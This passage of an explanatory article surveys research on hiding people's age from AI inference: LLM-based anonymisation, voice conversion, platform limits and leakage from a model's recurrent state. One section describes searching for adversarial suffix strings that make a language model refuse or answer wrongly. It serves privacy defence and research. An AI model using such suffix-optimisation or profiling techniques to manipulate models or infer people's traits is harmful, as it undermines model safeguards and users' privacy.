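Only about 14 rewrites used ambiguity, so its lead over deletion could be due to chance. Rewording did much worse than every other method because it can leave the strongest clues in place. If the woman on the forum changes "queuing" to "standing in line", the album still indicates her age, whereas changing "the Oasis album" to "an album" removes the best clue.

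Participants edited invented comments by strangers, so they may have tried less hard than they would with their own posts. But the researchers told them which trait to hide, and people posting online don't get that guidance.

### One model guesses, another rewrites

An LLM can find clues that people miss. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability in a method called adversarial anonymisation. One LLM, the attacker, reads the text and tries to infer each trait the writer wants to hide, explaining its reasoning. Another LLM uses those guesses to remove or generalise the clues behind them. The attacker then guesses again from the new version alone. The cycle repeats until the attacker can no longer infer any of the traits, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

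In the woman's case, the attacker might first infer her age from the album and the paper round. Once the rewriter has replaced them with "saving up for music", the attacker might use a weaker clue, the child starting university. A single round of rewriting could easily leave that clue in place.

Staab and colleagues also changed how to measure success, counting an anonymisation as successful only if a strong LLM could no longer infer the trait. Earlier tests counted how many revealing phrases a program had removed, which can be misleading. In their example, someone writes, "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". A program that deletes only the second sentence removes half of the revealing phrases, but a reader who knows that the iPhone came out in 2007 can still work out that the writer was born around 1998.

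In adversarial anonymisation, GPT-4 rewrites comments after seeing an attacker model's guesses about the person who wrote them. Researchers tested this on 426 of the real Reddit profiles from their earlier study. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled traits from the original comments and 66.3% after commercial redaction. Adversarial anonymisation reduced this to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing the attacker's guesses, five rounds hid less than two rounds of the full method.

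Each round also removed some of the meaning. Fifty people rated how well samples of the rewritten text preserved the original. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Redacted text scored 0.47, and people found it much harder to read.

Each round of anonymisation cost less than 3.5 cents a comment with the most expensive model. A small Llama model could do all five rounds for about 0.2 cents a comment. People can also run open models on their own computers, so they don't have to show the original post to a chatbot company.

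### How much of the age signal goes

Those results combine eight traits. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for age separately for several defences, on SynthPAI and on a set of Reddit-style questions and answers. The table also shows how well each defence preserved meaning and readability in the question-and-answer set, where the original text scores 100%.

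| Version of the text | Age right, questions and answers | Age right, SynthPAI | Meaning kept | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Commercial redaction | 37.9% | 34.2% | 79% | 37% |
| Paraphrasing program | 48.2% | 38.5% | 94% | 97% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 32.9% | 32.5% | 83% | 100% |
| Shen's method | 40.0% | 33.3% | 96% | 100% |

Paraphrasing barely affected the guesses about age, which fits the survey, where rewording also failed. Adversarial anonymisation did best on both datasets, but on SynthPAI it lowered accuracy on age by only six points. It hid location far better, lowering accuracy from 59.3% to 16.3% on the questions and answers and from 32.8% to zero on SynthPAI.

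One reason is that a blind guess at age is often right. Always guessing the median age is within five years for 24% of SynthPAI's authors, while hardly any blind guess would name the right city. If Shen's team allowed the same five-year margin, the attacker was about 15 points more accurate than a blind guess when it read the original comments, and rewriting them removed about six of those points. Also, a few place names or landmarks often reveal where someone lives, but almost everything people write about work, family, health and free time contains clues to their age.

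Staab and colleagues noticed a related problem when trying to hide a writer's sex. After the rewriter had removed every mention that she was female, the attacker still guessed correctly because the text was about lipstick. The researchers weren't sure whether to count her sex as hidden. The same uncertainty applies when a model puts a writer in her forties only because she complains about her knees.

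Shen's method deliberately keeps some of the evidence. An LLM identifies the post's purpose, such as sharing news or presenting oneself to others, and rules then limit how much the text may reveal about each trait for that purpose. If the woman's purpose was to share a birthday, the method might keep the milestone and remove the album. In the question-and-answer test, it preserved more meaning than adversarial anonymisation, but the attacker guessed age correctly seven points more often.

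*Stop Tracking Me!* makes the edits more precise by identifying the words that an open model weights most heavily just before it guesses a trait. The rewriter receives those words along with the attacker's step-by-step reasoning. With Llama 2 13B as the attacker, accuracy fell from 36.4% to 23.6% for age and from 73.6% to 6.9% for location.

### Finding the posts that reveal age

Losing meaning would be a much bigger drawback of rewriting ten years of posts than the expense. Khan and colleagues built GraphProfiler to find the few posts a guess is based on. It goes through a user's posts one at a time, extracts the people, activities, places and life events in them, and links these in a network that records which post each item came from. When GPT-4o infers a trait, it has to cite items in the network, which the program uses to look up the original posts.

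Among Reddit users in the test who displayed their ages, a median of 2.6% of a user's posts were cited to support the guess about age. The users had 450 comments on average, so someone with a typical history might need to review about 12 comments. When an LLM was given only the cited posts, it inferred the user's age or sex correctly 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it was given the same number of random posts.

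Deleting the cited posts helped less than this suggests. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose traits the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and tried again. The system was still right 73.3% of the time. When they deleted the same number of random posts, it was right 88.3% of the time. Removing a few random posts should hardly matter, so most of that 12-point drop probably came from lucky first guesses that failed on a second attempt. The cited posts themselves account for roughly the other 15 points. (These figures cover age and sex together, and half of all blind guesses about sex are right.)

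In a long posting history, other posts can replace almost any deleted clue to age. If a woman deletes a post about Oasis, one about her first mobile phone may still reveal her age. Khan and colleagues suggest checking and rewriting posts repeatedly until the guess at her age fails. The checking tool is equally useful to somebody who wants to profile her, since it also shows them which posts to read.

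### Getting the model to refuse

A company that runs an LLM could train it to refuse to guess people's ages. Few models do this reliably because, according to *Stop Tracking Me!*, a request to guess a writer's age looks harmless, unlike a request for bomb-making instructions, and so doesn't trigger their safety training. Refusals would also interfere with harmless uses, including adversarial anonymisation, which needs a model that will guess.

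The same paper proposes that writers protect themselves by adding a short string of text to the end of a post, which makes an LLM refuse to profile the author. To find the string, a program starts with a handwritten phrase and swaps in randomly chosen fragments. It first keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I", then changes that make the next word more likely to be "cannot" or "apologize". The search can take up to 10,000 attempts, but a string that works on one post often works on others.

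With such strings, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on age fell to zero. A string tuned on three Llama models together also worked on two newer ones. Qwen 2.5 tended to answer anyway, so the researchers searched for strings that led it to the wrong answer.

The program needs the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers couldn't tune a string for GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker could defeat the defence by deleting the odd-looking text at the end of the post. A word-count model like the Facebook lexicon can't produce a refusal, because it only adds up numbers.

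### Changing the voice

Voice conversion software re-creates a recording in someone else's voice. In one widely used design, a network trained for speech recognition turns the recording into features that describe the sounds of the words, and a second step measures the pitch. A final network, called a vocoder, then generates new audio from the features, the pitch and an embedding of a different speaker.

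Much of the research on this follows the VoicePrivacy challenges, which have set researchers shared tasks since 2020. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) required systems to hide who was speaking while preserving the words and the "paralinguistic attributes", which are features of speech other than the words, such as tone. Each system had to give all of a person's recordings the same new voice, and give different people different voices. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) covers the 2024 round, which received 36 systems.

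The 2026 rules, as described in *Listen to the Features* (2026), use three scores. The equal error rate (EER) shows how often an attacker fails to identify a speaker when the attacker has the anonymisation system and other anonymised recordings of each speaker. The other two measure how well software can still transcribe the words and recognise the emotion. None of the three measures whether age can still be inferred. *FeatureSense* (2025) pointed out that there was no standard way to measure how much a recording reveals about traits such as age and sex.

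A system can therefore score well on hiding a speaker's identity while leaving their age easy to hear. Suppose it converts a 70-year-old's phone call so that nobody can tell which of 1,000 callers she is. The design described above keeps the timing of the original recording, so she still speaks slowly and pauses where she did before. Speech tends to slow with age, so her timing is still a clue to how old she is.

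*Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) makes the same point about identity. Most systems mainly change timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note, but accent, rhythm and speaking style can still reveal who is speaking. Voice conversion also leaves the words unchanged, so a mention of her pension would remain. However, Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that models could barely match speakers by age group from transcripts.

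*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) tested age directly, using one recording per speaker and four anonymisation methods.

| Method | How it changes the voice | Accuracy on age |
|---|---|---|
| McAdams | Shifts the formants | 56% |
| NAC | Rebuilds the audio with a neural codec | 65% |
| ASRBN | Combines speech features and pitch with a new voice | 36% |
| STTTS | Transcribes the speech, then synthesises it again | 31% |

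The table shows that the choice of method matters a great deal. The attacker made half as many correct guesses against STTTS, which discards most of the original sound, as against NAC. But the attacker had trained only on ordinary speech, so the figures probably overstate how safe all four methods are.

In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could still identify a speaker's gender and accent after ASRBN had converted the recordings. Comparing the embeddings of two recordings did no better than chance at telling whether the speakers shared either trait. But when the attacker adapted by training a basic classifier on converted speech, it recovered both almost perfectly. The researchers had chosen the new voices by gender and accent, which may have made the task easier, and they did not test age. Even so, 36% may be far from the best an attacker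 could do.

The adapted attackers were also much better at identifying people. In one test, the attackers had 200 recordings of each speaker to compare with a new one, and set the threshold to accept only one in 1,000 non-matching pairs. An off-the-shelf program recognised 0.3% of the matching pairs. A version trained further on converted speech, which compared each new recording with the closest of the 200, recognised 59%. The 2026 challenge has also adopted a stronger attacker, and *LiveAnon* (2026) notes that its EERs can't be compared with those from 2024.

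Developers can reduce the traces of the original speaker that remain after voice conversion. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) found such traces in every system it examined, and further training reduced them with little effect on intelligibility. In its tests, *LiveAnon* gave every speaker the same new voice, so the choice of voice reveals nothing about the speaker, but this would make a group call very confusing.

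A better defence would be to choose which trait to hide. Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation* and trained a network to separate a speaker's sex from the rest of their voice embedding. They named age among the traits that embeddings contain, but tested the method only on sex. A version for age would have to change the pace of speech as well as the voice.

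### What platforms can hold back

Limits on bulk access make it slower to profile a whole platform. If a site let each account read 500 profiles a day, a data broker with one account would need about five and a half years to read a million, but one with 1,000 accounts would need two days. The limit works only if the site also catches people who open accounts in bulk or read its public pages without logging in. It does nothing against a stalker, who needs only one profile, or against the platform itself.

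A platform can also limit how much of each person's history strangers see. Word-count models such as the Facebook lexicon need a lot of text, so hiding posts after a month would weaken them considerably. Hiding old posts would help less against an LLM, which can infer age from a single post about a first iPhone.

Storing less about age reduces the damage from a leak. A service that only needs to keep children out of an adult section can store only that the user is over 18 and delete the date of birth. A leak would then reveal only that the user is an adult, instead of which of about 29,000 possible dates of birth they have, counting ages 18 to 97. If another company checks the age, it can send the service just a yes or no. Persona, which handles ChatGPT's age checks, sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, which is more than a yes-or-no check needs.

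A yes-or-no record of whether a user is 18 can still reveal their date of birth. If a service updates these records automatically and logs that an account changed from "no" to "yes" on 14 March 2027, the owner was born on 14 March 2009. The service can avoid this by updating everyone's status once every few months and deleting the old value. Accounts marked "no" still form a list of children, which needs protection however little else it contains.

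Deleting a date of birth does little if the platform keeps the posts, since it can estimate the age from them again. A data broker that deletes an inferred age can also estimate it again if the person's posts are still public. Deleting the posts is more effective, but it doesn't remove existing copies. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used, for example, were already in several large public archives.

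### What a model keeps after the text is gone

A chatbot can hold evidence of a person's age even after the company deletes the text of their conversations. Some recent LLMs, including Qwen 3.5, keep a running memory called a recurrent state. If the service reuses that state in a later session, the earlier conversations still affect the model's answers.

In November 2026, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* showed that an LLM's recurrent state alone reveals age, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 6.56 years compared with 11.30 for the baseline. The method did not involve asking the LLM any questions, so training the LLM to refuse to guess ages would have made no difference.

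Deleting a sentence from the visible conversation doesn't remove its effect on the state. In another experiment, the researchers put a private fact with four possible values into a conversation, then added 24 exchanges about public topics. A predictor still predicted the right value 42% of the time, compared with 21% for matching conversations without that fact.

They also tried to infer age from a graphics card's power use. The model ran in one partition of a shared card, while an ordinary user account on the same machine read the power meter for the whole card. For 60 authors, the MAE was 7.78 years, compared with 11.33 for guessing the median. That test isolated the effect of the recurrent state. In a more realistic test, where the service kept everything the model normally stores, the error was 9.64 years. Even this version needed repeated requests, reference conversations and permission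 to read the meter, so it is far from a practical attack on a commercial chatbot.

The researchers advise companies to protect the state as carefully as the text that produced it, and to clear or recompute it at the end of each session. Clearing it makes the chatbot slightly less convenient, because it must then reread its notes about a user or do without them. Cloud companies that share cards between customers should also hide the power readings.

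### Which defences hold up against a better guesser?

A defence that works against current models may fail against newer ones. *Stop Tracking Me!* provides the best evidence on this for text. It tested several LLMs as attackers on the SynthPAI comments, before and after GPT-4o rewrote them using the method that picks out the revealing words. Its figures cover all eight traits.

| Attacker | Right on original comments | Right on rewritten comments |
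|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 34.7% |

GPT-4o beat the smallest model by 26 points on the original comments but by only nine on the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore held up fairly well against the stronger model, probably because it removes evidence instead of disguising it. These attackers all date from 2025 or earlier, though, and a more capable one might use clues that GPT-4o missed when it rewrote the comments.

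Tests can also overstate how well a rewriter works if it misses the same clues as the attacker. Staab and colleagues found that, by the fifth round, GPT-4's rewriting looked about four points better when GPT-4 was the attacker than when other strong models were. Good test results don't guarantee protection against a more capable attacker, or one with extra information. If a friend posts "Happy 47th!" on the woman's page, even the best rewriting of her own posts won't hide her age.

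Strings that trigger refusals are the most fragile defence because they leave all the evidence of age in the post. Voice conversion is moderately robust. It replaces much of the sound but leaves timing and words, which an attacker who adapts to the defence can learn to use.

Leaving a detail out is the most robust choice, provided that no other post, friend or archive supplies it, because no method can use evidence that isn't there. The same applies to a date of birth that a company never collected and a model state that it cleared. The woman can't choose who will read what she posts, or when. The oldest Reddit comments in the GPT-4 tests had been online for about 11 years when the model processed them, so their writers could not have tested their wording against it.
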